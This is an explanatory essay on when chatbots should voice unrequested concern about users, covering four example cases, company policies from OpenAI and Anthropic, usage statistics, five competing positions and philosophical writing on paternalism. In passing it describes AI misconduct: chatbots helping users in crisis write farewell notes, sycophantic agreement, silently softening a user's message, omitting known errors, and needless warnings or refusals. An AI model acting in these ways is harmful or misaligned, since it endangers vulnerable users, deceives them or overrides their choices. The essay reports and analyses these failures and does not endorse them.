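# When should a conversational AI voice concern about the user it is talking to?

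## What does it mean for a chatbot to voice concern about its user?

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. People use chatbots to fix code or polish letters, but also to talk about debts, marriages and bad nights. Sometimes what they write suggests that they are in danger, have lost touch with reality, or are about to harm their own interests. The chatbot can then keep to the request, or it can voice concern, which means telling the user, unasked, that something about their state, beliefs or plans is worrying, or asking them about it. The term refers to what the chatbot says and leaves open whether software can worry.

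### Four cases

- Case A: late at night, a user writes that they wish they could fall asleep and never wake up.
- Case B: after weeks of chat, a user is sure they have made a discovery that will change the world. They have stopped sleeping, and they want help announcing it.
- Case C: a user wants help writing a message that cuts off a sister. The chatbot has the user's side of the quarrel and nothing else.
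- Case D: a user has been coding with the chatbot for six hours, and it is past midnight.

The sentence in case A may express what clinicians call passive ideation, a wish to be dead without thoughts of killing oneself. Active ideation includes such thoughts, and intent adds some readiness to act. The same sentence may also come from a new parent who badly needs a night's sleep. Case B could be the start of a manic episode, or an excited amateur having a bad week. In case C, nobody's life is at stake and the user is probably competent to run their own family affairs, but the message may be hard to take back and it affects someone who has had no say. Case D is hardly a problem, but it is included because a chatbot that comments on late nights will do so very often.

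(Anyone for whom case A is close to home can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or ring the Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

### From simply helping to telling someone else

A chatbot can reply in several ways between doing as asked and raising an alarm. The table ranks them by how intrusive they are, using case B as the example.

| Response | What it could look like in case B |
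|---|---|
| Simply help | The chatbot drafts the announcement. |
| Mention a risk | It drafts the announcement and adds that long sleeplessness impairs judgment. |
| Ask a question | It asks how much the user has slept this week. |
| State worry | It tells the user that the lost sleep, together with such certainty, is worrying. |
| Challenge | It gives reasons to doubt the discovery, such as an error in the argument. |
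| Refer | It recommends a doctor, a crisis line or a friend. |
| Refuse | It declines to work on the announcement. |
| Alert someone else | The company behind the chatbot contacts a person the user knows. |

The table is ordered by how much the user gives up, from a moment's attention at the top to control over who knows about their situation at the bottom. The order is approximate, because a direct question about suicide may feel more intrusive than a phone number at the end of a reply, and a chatbot can refuse a task without commenting on the user.

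One message can also take several of these steps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer acknowledges the fear, then challenges the belief by flatly denying that any outside force can take or insert thoughts. It offers grounding exercises and refers the user to a clinician, a trusted friend or the 988 line. It ends by asking which part frightens the user most, and it includes no refusal.

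For this reason, studies that lump the steps together are hard to use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found "pushback" in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, counting any time Claude resisted or refused something the user had said or requested. That figure includes both declining to give dangerous weight-loss advice and questioning a user's harsh view of themselves, so we cannot tell from it how often Claude voiced concern.

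Simply helping is more or less neutral in case D, but it can be harmful in other cases. Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants for its *Mental Health Evaluation* (2026). The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. In many of the remaining failures, the model followed the user's instructions well but missed what they meant, treating the user's situation as a practical task and, for instance, helping to write farewell notes to family.

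Alerting someone else, at the other end of the table, has recently become a product feature. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name one person whom the company may notify. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that looks seriously dangerous, ChatGPT tells the user that a notification may follow and encourages them to reach out to their contact themselves. Trained staff review the situation before any notice is sent, and the notice gives the general reason but none of the conversation. The feature covers only self-harm, so case B would not trigger it. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can also receive notifications of possible self-harm, as OpenAI explained in a July 2026 post on teenagers' access to AI. The same post shows a reminder that encourages a teenager to pause and step away, which is roughly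 the response case D would call for, if it calls for one.

### False alarms and missed cases

A chatbot can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is voicing concern to a user who did not need it, such as giving a crisis line to a tired parent who used a figure of speech. A missed case is failing to voice concern to a user who was at risk. Both depend on the user's actual situation, so a chatbot can reason sensibly from the information it had and still make either error.

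Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangerous conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its own detection software has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations, and their rarity makes the tradeoff worse. The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. An unnecessary call to the user's mother could do much more harm than an unnecessary sentence, which irritates the user for a second.

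Anthropic's standing instructions to its chatbot appear to rest on that difference. Under Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should end a purely factual answer about suicide by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. Students researching essays will get this note too, so Anthropic has in effect accepted many very mild false alarms to reach the few people whose interest is more than factual.

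The two errors fit cases A and B better than case C. With enough information, a clinician could say whether the user in case A was at risk. No one could determine in the same way whether the user in case C "needed" to hear a doubt about the message to the sister, because that depends on what a good life would be for the user, with or without the sister, and on who gets to judge. Even in the clinical cases, companies seldom find out which error they have made. Anthropic's 2025 study of supportive conversations covered only what people wrote within single conversations, so it could not show what happened to them afterward.

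### What a chatbot has to go on

In most conversations the chatbot has only text, so it cannot see whether the user is crying, drunk or laughing. The words may also be a poor guide. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, points out that people in distress often express it indirectly or in metaphor, or hide it for fear of stigma. The one sentence in Case A, for example, is a common idiom for exhaustion and also a common way to say something much worse.

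The chatbot often lacks the user's history too. Claude's users can turn memory of past chats on or off. If memory is off and the user in case B opens a new conversation, Claude receives a bold idea and a request for editing, but no record of the weeks of escalation. It learns of the lost sleep only if the user mentions it. A language model also has no clock, so it can comment on the hour in case D only if the application supplies the time or the user reveals it.

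Anthropic reminds Claude in the system prompt that its understanding depends on "the user's input, which Claude is not able to verify". This weakens the case for concern and the case for reassurance equally, because the chatbot cannot confirm either that the user is in danger or that the user is a novelist doing research. In case C, the chatbot knows the sister only from the user's description. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. The company treats this as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warrant, but the model would have no better basis for confidently defending the partner.

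Unlike a worried friend, a chatbot has the whole current conversation word for word, at least until it grows too long for the model to process. The chatbot may also be the only one the user tells. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told no one about it. Some of them may still have told a parent or doctor about the underlying problem. For those who hadn't, no one else would notice the problem if the chatbot missed it.

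### How companies set the behaviour

Three mechanisms determine whether a chatbot voices concern to the user in case A. The largest is training. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' well-being, which reports tests from November 2025, describes rewarding the model during training for appropriate answers on suicide and self-harm. The company determines what is appropriate using human feedback on how Claude should act and data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI uses detailed written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to train its models and score them. The guides describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and does not want. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, as measured against its own guides. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another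 only 71% to 77% of the time, so such guides settle some questions on which experts differ.

The system prompt, which comes next, is a set of standing instructions that a company or developer gives the model before the user's first message. In the September 2026 prompt for its consumer apps, Anthropic asks Claude to assume that an adult user is capable. If the user shows signs of mania or psychosis and seems unaware of them, Claude should share its concerns openly and avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. It should not name a diagnosis that the user has not mentioned or mistake reasonable disagreement for a loss of contact with reality. All of these instructions are directly relevant to case B. A developer who builds a different product on the same model writes a different prompt, which may include none of them.

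On Claude's website, a separate classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen, looks for signs of suicidal thinking. When it finds them, the site shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so the user in case A might see a gentle, conversational reply from the model beside a crisis banner, because the two systems work independently. Other triggers, such as the length of a chat, can lead Anthropic to attach a reminder to the user's message for the model to read.

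Transluce compared the consumer apps with the underlying models that developers pay to use, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners. This suggests that how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis depends mostly on its training, and much less on the instructions the app adds.

### How often the question arises

The most widely used estimates come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. For a billion weekly users, these shares come to about 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the others. These totals are rough because they combine percentages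 from 2025 with a user count from 2026, and OpenAI warned that the percentages might change materially as its methods improved. Researchers still had nothing better from the company a year later, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, cites the same 0.15%.

The suicide figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, and case A contains neither. The 1.5 million therefore excludes people who write sentences like the one in case A, and their number is unknown.

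Newer work outside the companies shows how much the definition matters. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. When they required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When they counted any mental health content, 4.90% did, about 23 times as many. Case A would probably fail the narrow test, because the user has not asked for help. The 0.21% neither confirms nor corrects OpenAI's 0.15%, because the study counted conversations while OpenAI counted users, and the people in a public collection may differ from ChatGPT's users at large.

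Everyday decisions are far more common than emergencies. Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that roughly 6% of those sought personal guidance, which it defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. In 2025, it had classed only 2.9% of conversations as emotionally or psychologically motivated. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 dealt with relationships and personal reflection. Each study defined its category differently, so the rise from 1.9% to 6% doesn't show a trend. Even the 6% may leave out case C, whose user has already decided about the sister and only wants the message written, and it certainly leaves out case D. Yet most tests of chatbots in this area have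 focused on emergencies, as OpenAI observed in September 2026 when it released a broader test.

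## What are the main positions on when it should speak up?

None of the companies or researchers discussed below would have a chatbot ignore a user who is plainly suicidal. They disagree about how much less than that should be enough to make it speak up. Their answers fall into five positions:

- Deference: adults get what they ask for, and the chatbot voices concern only on request or in an emergency.
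- Inform, then respect: the chatbot raises what the user may have overlooked, then leaves the decision to them.
- The frank friend: the chatbot tells users unwelcome things, as someone who cared about them would.
- Early referral: at signs of risk, the chatbot slows down and points the user to other people.
- Long-run well-being: developers train the chatbot for how users' lives go over time, even where that conflicts with what users want to hear now.

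Hardly anyone holds just one of these positions in every case. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, draws on most of them. The October 27, 2025 version has detailed rules and sample replies on mental health, while the October 29, 2026 version is organised around five values. Both are statements of aims, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the earlier one that its live models did not yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

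### Deference

The best argument for deference is that the user knows more about the situation than the chatbot does. In case C, the user has presumably known the sister for a lifetime, while the chatbot has only a few paragraphs about her. The user also has to live with the result. Second-guessing is irritating from even one acquaintance, and a popular chatbot would do it to a billion users.

OpenAI starts from a similar position. Its 2025 Model Spec describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also ranks its rules by how easily others can override them. No user or developer can override a "root" rule. An explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, and hints in the conversation are enough to override a guideline. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as it can in the guideline group, partly to avoid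 being paternalistic.

Some of the sample replies show that deference rules out raising mild concerns when nothing is wrong. One user asks whether it is okay to enjoy erotica with their wife. OpenAI approves a warm yes and rejects, as judgmental, a reply that invites the user to consider whether the habit fits their values and personal growth. Another user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI wants a cheerful yes without a lecture on the nation's failings.

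OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more principled reason. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI defends this on grounds of human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The same reasoning applies on a small scale in case C, where a chatbot that set out to improve the user's family life would be pursuing a goal the user never gave it.

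Another argument for deference is more commercial. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for the long-run position in their conference paper *Position*, but they call it a credible view that chatbots should stay close to what most users immediately want. Such chatbots are easy to use and rarely confrontational. One built to pursue people's long-term good could feel intrusive or moralising, and users might abandon it.

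Deference relies heavily on its exception for emergencies, but that exception does not settle case A, because nobody can tell from one sentence whether there is an emergency. The chatbot would have to ask, which is already a way of voicing concern. Deference also treats the request as a full statement of what the user wants, and often it isn't. In case D, the user who asks for one more bug fix hasn't said whether they want to hear about the time.

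### Inform, then respect

OpenAI's 2026 revision addresses that gap. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in situations its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse".

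The company asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to more time to think. Its example is an email written in anger, which the user might later regret sending. The model can mention that possibility when appropriate, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

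Under this position, the chatbot in case C should say once that the message may be hard to take back, perhaps offer a calmer version, and then write whichever one the user picks. It should not refuse or quietly tone the message down. A chatbot that softens the draft without saying so acts on its own guess about what the user will want next month, and the user may never find out.

Two of the five values in OpenAI's new Model Spec, care and facilitating human agency, bear on when an AI should speak up. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On that definition, unrequested information can add to a user's agency, whereas under strict deference it seems intrusive. Care, which here is closer to a professional's duty of care than to affection,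 covers paying attention to the situation of "those affected", following the norms of the profession or social setting, and doing dependable work. "Those affected" need not be users, so the sister in case C seems to count.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* takes a similar position, in draft text that a developer could adopt. It describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", which will often need to ask clarifying questions before it advises. The post reports that leading models raised some important considerations less often than they should have, but accepts that an AI can also be annoying or push an agenda.

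Honesty is another reason for this position. Under the 2025 Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth counts as a lie by omission, which OpenAI forbids by default. If the chatbot in case B finds an error in the user's argument and drafts the announcement without mentioning it, that looks very much like such a lie, even though the user asked only for a draft.

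However, informing people is not entirely neutral. The same document bars a model from steering users through selective emphasis, and any short warning is selective. In case C, a chatbot could tell the user that people often regret breaking with family, and also that some are relieved. Mentioning only the regret steers the user away from the break, while covering every consequence adds an essay to the message they wanted. Someone has to choose which consequences to mention by guessing what the user cares about, and the position was supposed to avoid acting on such guesses.

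The other difficulty is that "when appropriate" is vague. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, so some vagueness is deliberate. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and therefore teach little about hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of these examples, since most people have sent one and regretted it, and waiting until morning usually does little harm. The message to the sister looks similar, but the user may have been thinking about it for ten years.

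### The frank friend

A frank friend goes further than an adviser who lists considerations. The friend says "I think this is a mistake", and may say it again next week. Supporters of building chatbots this way argue that we value such people because they don't just please us. Anderson and colleagues point out that a trained therapist does not accept every story a client brings, and that a caring mentor does not call every idea good. Users also learn nothing from a chatbot's agreement if it always agrees.

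The closest match in the 2025 Spec is the "firm sounding board" that OpenAI wants its assistant to be, willing to disagree respectfully and challenge the user's thinking. In one example, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The assistant may not reply that she surely will, because the Spec rules out even kind lies. In another, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the assistant fails if it praises the poem without mentioning the error. Rules against sycophancy require a frank answer when a user asks a question, as both of these users did, but a friend sometimes speaks up without being asked.

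Two other examples, both from the Spec's section on users' ties to other people, are closer to case C, but they suggest different answers. In one, a user feels like giving up on people and is considering no longer talking to any of their friends. The approved reply allows that a short break can be fine, warns that talking to no one may leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the other, a user asks outright whether to leave a partner. The approved reply gives no opinion, though a frank friend probably would. It tells the user that only they can decide and asks when their feelings began to change.

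OpenAI does not explain why the two differ. A plausible reading is that withdrawing from everybody is bad for almost anyone, while leaving one particular person may be good or bad and outsiders can't tell which. If so, case C belongs with the break-up, since it concerns one sister. A chatbot would have more reason to treat it like the first example if it also knew that the user had cut off three other relatives this year.

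This position may fit Anthropic's approach better than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. Friendship is easier to describe as a matter of character than as a list of permitted remarks. Anthropic also uses its system prompt to ask Claude to share its concerns openly with a user who shows signs of mania, which fits this position too. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI's revision removed kindness and "love humanity" when it retired style guidance. Mowshowitz would rather have seen them promoted, and sees caring about people as more than a question of style.

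The comparison with a friend has limits. A friend has usually met the sister, or at least heard about her in calmer moods, and can ring up a week later to apologise for having been too harsh. The friend's opinion is also one of several the user will hear, while a chatbot's may carry more weight than it deserves. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this kind of use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used chatbots in this way and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. The sample is small, and the participants' dissatisfaction doesn't show that the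 advice was bad. Still, if many users take a chatbot's opinion as a ruling, it is riskier for a chatbot to be blunt than for a friend.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for ways in which AI undermines people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Both flattery and a confident verdict on someone's marriage can undermine judgment.

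### Early referral

Supporters of early referral argue that a chatbot can see and check little about a user, whereas a doctor or relative can look in on them the next day. The harm from a missed case may be irreversible, while an unnecessary referral is usually a small annoyance. They therefore think the chatbot should slow the conversation down early and refer the user to other people, without trying to judge by itself how serious the situation is.

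OpenAI came closest to this position in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and "guide people toward real-world support". The section on self-harm, delusions and mania in that month's Model Spec is a root rule, so no user can switch it off. If the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's life, the model should respond as it would to an open disclosure. An indirect remark can be enough, such as one that everyone would be better off if the user went away. Case A's sentence is more ambiguous and may not "strongly suggest" such a risk by itself, though it might after an evening of talk about hopelessness.

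The rules on delusions are more graded. In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, and seems untroubled by it. The approved reply takes a curious tone, noting that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asking about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. In the next example, the user adds that this is starting to cause them stress. The curious reply then counts as a minor failing because it ignores the distress. The preferred reply suggests talking to a clinician or someone trusted, and gives a crisis line in case the user feels unsafe. The belief is much the same in both examples, and the distress triggers the referral.

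Mania is harder to fit into that scheme because a manic person may feel wonderful. OpenAI handles it with a separate example that is close to case B. After two nights without sleep, a user feels incredible, senses that universal truths are near, and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Instead of listing flights, the approved reply mentions the lost sleep and the possibly impulsive decision, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a loved one. The rejected reply celebrates the user's energy and lists flights.

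This answer seems to conflict with the 2026 passage on angry emails. A model that informs users and then respects their choices would mention the lost sleep and still find the flights, since adults may fly to Iceland on a whim. The two are consistent if a sleepless and elated person's request is a poor guide to what that person wants. That is a large assumption to make from one message, which could also come from a student who has just finished exams. The value of the Iceland reply depends on how often the assumption is right.

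The 2025 document also specifies how the model should refer users to help. When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the model should acknowledge the pain, encourage contact with someone they trust, and give crisis numbers. If the model opens by saying it is not a therapist and then gives a number, that counts as a violation, as does changing the subject. OpenAI also asks the model never to quit such a conversation and not to diagnose the user. In this form of referral, the chatbot directs the user to other people but stays in the conversation. A cruder version, in which the chatbot gives a phone number and withdraws, would also meet the definition of early referral, and critics of the position often have that version in mind.

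### Long-run well-being

The remaining position concerns what developers train a chatbot to achieve. Anderson and colleagues want every provider of large language models to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. By well-being they mean, broadly, how far a conversation supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time. They do not commit to any one philosophical theory of it.

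Their argument begins with how companies now train chatbots. Human raters compare candidate replies and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. This works well for code or summaries, where people can judge success right away. It works less well for someone who repeatedly asks whether another person's mixed signals mean interest. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may win every comparison. But over several weeks, such reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of individual replies won't capture that harm.

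Anderson and colleagues suggest three replacements for this signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or giving emotional support without endorsing the user's version of events. The second is to have another model read part of a conversation, predict how things will turn out, and reward the chatbot based on that prediction. The third is to ask users days or weeks later how things went, and train on the conversations that led to less regret. They acknowledge that these follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and they recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent. They propose these methods but do not report training a model with them.

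In this mode, the user would first choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what it is told, a collaborator thinks the matter through with the user, and a coach challenges them. The coach should briefly explain its objections in terms of the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user can overrule it. The chatbot would also look for patterns across a conversation, including repeated requests for reassurance, rising certainty on weak evidence, disrupted sleep, and reliance on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. If it found one, it could slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode, before moving to stronger suggestions or outside help. Case B includes two of these patterns, and a system that judges each message separately could miss both.

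The obvious objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues address it by giving users a choice, letting them reverse it, and telling them what the mode is for. They admit that this doesn't fully remove the problem, because defaults and labels also steer people.

Training a model to reduce regret builds forecasts of regret into its behavior. OpenAI's 2026 passage warns against treating a prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A user also can't easily tell whether a coach's doubt about the message to the sister comes from the user's own goals or from what made other users less regretful. Asking for a reason helps only if the reason given is the real one.

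The opt-in also weakens the proposal where people may need it most. The user in case B would have had to choose the coach before the sleepless weeks began, and could switch back to the concierge if the coach became tiresome. The paper leaves the default unchanged, so it doesn't directly address users who never change the setting, who will be the majority if people treat it as they treat other settings. A developer could make the well-being objective the default for everyone, but that would be a different proposal, and the paternalism objection would apply to it in full.

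### Where the positions agree and part

In case A, all five positions lead the chatbot to ask what the user meant, because even under deference it has to find out whether there is an emergency. They differ only on whether it should give a crisis line with the question or wait for the user's answer.

The positions differ most on Case B. Much depends on whether possible mania counts as an emergency. A deferential chatbot would refer the user for help if it does and write the announcement if it doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 rules in effect treat it as an emergency.

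Early referral is one of the more intrusive positions in case B, but in case C it gives the AI almost no reason to voice concern, because a quarrel with a sister is no sign of danger. The frank friend position gives it the most reason to speak up in case C. The positions should not be ranked from hands-off to intrusive, because early referral responds to danger, the frank friend to bad decisions, and the coach to patterns over time. A developer can therefore combine them, as OpenAI does, and most of the practical disagreement is about which position should govern which kind of conversation.

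Under most of these positions, the AI should say nothing in Case D. One late night is not a pattern, and a remark about bedtime is the sort of thing that makes people stop using a product.

The defenders of these positions have not judged the four cases themselves, so the table applies their reasoning to each one. The last row assumes that the user has turned on the coach.

| Position | Case A: wishes never to wake up | Case B: sleepless, with a great discovery | Case C: message cutting off a sister | Case D: coding past midnight |
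|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Ask what the user means, in case it is an emergency. | Draft the announcement, unless the signs of mania amount to an emergency. | Write the message. | Keep coding. |
| Inform, then respect | Ask, and offer sources of support. | Mention the lost sleep and any error in the argument, then draft it if the user still wants it. | Say once that it may be hard to take back, then write it. | Keep coding; mention tiredness only if it affects the work. |
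| Frank friend | Ask, and say that the sentence is worrying. | Say plainly that the discovery looks doubtful and the lost sleep is worrying. | Ask what happened, give an honest opinion, then write it. | Perhaps suggest stopping for the night. |
| Early referral | Ask, and give a crisis line straight away. | Hold off on the announcement; encourage rest and contact with a doctor or someone trusted. | Write it, unless there are signs of danger or the user is withdrawing from everyone. | Keep coding. |
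| Long-run well-being | Ask, and help the user reach other people. | Name the pattern of the past weeks, slow down, and suggest outside help if it continues. | Ask how the user expects to feel about it in a year; write it if they overrule the doubt. | Say nothing about one night; raise it if late nights become a habit. |

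## Is unasked-for concern disrespectful to the user?

A user may respond to a chatbot's unasked-for concern by saying that their life is their own business. The user is objecting to what philosophers call paternalism, which means interfering with someone, or substituting one's judgment for theirs, for their own good and without their consent. Most philosophical writing on paternalism is about laws and doctors, which can force people to do things or keep things from them. A chatbot can mostly just talk, so it isn't obvious how much of the objection applies to it.

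### Mill and the unsafe bridge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

Mill thought a person's own good was a fine reason to argue with them, persuade them or plead with them, but not to compel them or punish them if they carry on. Others may offer advice and even force it on a person's attention, as long as that person remains the final judge. Mill called it a great misunderstanding to take his view as advice to leave people alone. He wished that people would point out one another's faults more freely than politeness allowed, which is close to the frank friend's view.

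In Mill's best-known example, someone starts to cross a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe, and there is no time to shout. The bystander may seize the walker and turn them back, because the walker does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander may warn the walker but not stop them, because only the walker can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

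This standard permits most of what a chatbot can do, since it can warn people but can't seize them. But Mill's main reason for restraint still applies, which is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true in general but wrong for this person. "People regret breaking with their family" is one such presumption, and in case C the chatbot has little else to rely on. Mill also held that we have a right to avoid company we don't want, though not to parade the avoidance. A chatbot that followed Mill would therefore comment more on the tone of the message to the sister than on the decision behind it.

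### Feinberg and voluntary choice

Most people would step in to keep someone confused or misinformed from getting hurt, and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to explain why doing so is compatible with respecting people's choices. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he argues that voluntariness comes in degrees. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and is free of pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, impulsiveness, alcohol and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg considers barely voluntary choices as alien to the person as somebody else's choices would be, so protecting the person from them does not override their will.

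Soft paternalism builds on this idea. It allows interference only as far as necessary to find out or ensure that a choice is informed and voluntary, while hard paternalism allows overriding even fully voluntary choices. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may stop people from harming themselves if they are not really choosing to, or step in briefly to find out whether they are. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies this to the bridge. If the walker speaks only Japanese and can't understand the warning, a soft paternalist would hold them back until it is clear that they know about the danger, then let them decide.

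A chatbot can do much the same by asking a question, which briefly interrupts the user and lets the chatbot find out what they know and mean. In case A, the chatbot can't tell whether the user wants to die or to get a night's sleep, so soft paternalism supports asking.

The idea needs a limit, because hardly any choice is fully voluntary and a chatbot that questioned every imperfect one would question almost every choice a user made. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* reports that Feinberg required a choice only to be voluntary enough, with a higher standard when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. A tired person's decision to keep coding easily meets that standard, but the same tiredness is a reason for care when someone is thinking about ending their life.

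Feinberg also lists five things to consider in judging a risk: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the risk is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to the person, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. Outsiders can estimate four of these, but how much the goal matters depends on the person. In case D, the harm of one late night is small, and the chatbot may have some idea of whether the bug will be fixed by two o'clock. But it doesn't know whether the user has a demonstration at nine that could save their company or is simply enjoying the work.

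Taken strictly, soft paternalism gives no ground for stopping an adult whose wish to die is fully voluntary. Far fewer people meet that condition than it may seem, since exhaustion, alcohol and depression all cloud judgment. The Stanford article argues that because we all know we can become depressed, we would all agree to at least a short intervention to find out whether depression is behind the wish and to try to treat it. Arneson goes further and rejects the absolute ban on hard paternalism. He thinks it is fanaticism to insist on non-interference when a person's good is at enormous risk and the interference is very slight. Asking someone what they meant is about as slight as interference gets, so the views of Mill, Feinberg and Arneson all allow the question in case A, for different reasons.

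Arneson also argues against the idea that a nonvoluntary choice isn't the chooser's own. Some people are impetuous and dislike careful planning as part of their settled character. If the user in case C writes the message to the sister in ten angry minutes, the haste may be entirely in character, so it is only weak evidence that they haven't thought the matter through.

### Can a sentence be paternalistic?

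Dworkin gives three conditions for an act, or a failure to act, to be paternalistic:

1. It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
2. It happens without that person's consent.
3. The one who does it does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Unasked-for concern nearly always meets the second condition. It also meets the third if the developer trained the chatbot to speak up for users' own good. But if the chatbot in case C mentions the sister's feelings for her sake rather than the user's, it doesn't meet the third condition. The user may not welcome that remark, but it is the kind of ordinary moral comment Mill thought people owed one another.

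Most of the dispute is about the first condition. A question or a warning leaves every option open, and the user can ignore it. Dworkin's clear examples of interference are threats of force, lies, withholding information a person has a right to, and imposing requirements. By that list, a chatbot is probably not paternalistic if it openly says that the message may be hard to take back, but it is if it softens the message without telling the user or won't write it until the user has slept on it. A chatbot can also be paternalistic by keeping quiet. If the one in case B finds an error in the discovery and doesn't mention it because it wants to spare the user's feelings, it arguably meets all three conditions.

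*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more widely, to include interference with a person's decision-making, which could cover a badly timed argument. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, an online discussion of a book on the subject, objects that the bar for paternalism is remarkably low if friendly warnings count. The book's own tests include whether an intervention is invited, self-imposed, or coercive, and whether people can go elsewhere. A chatbot's remark in case D is uninvited but not coercive, and the user can open a competing product in seconds.

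How the AI words its concern also matters. Cholbi (2016) points to passages in which Mill seems to object less to interfering with people's liberty than to moving them by non-rational means. Telling the user in case C that the sister will be heartbroken and that it will be their fault takes away none of the user's options, but it uses guilt to sway them. On this reading of Mill, that would be worse than a blunt argument.

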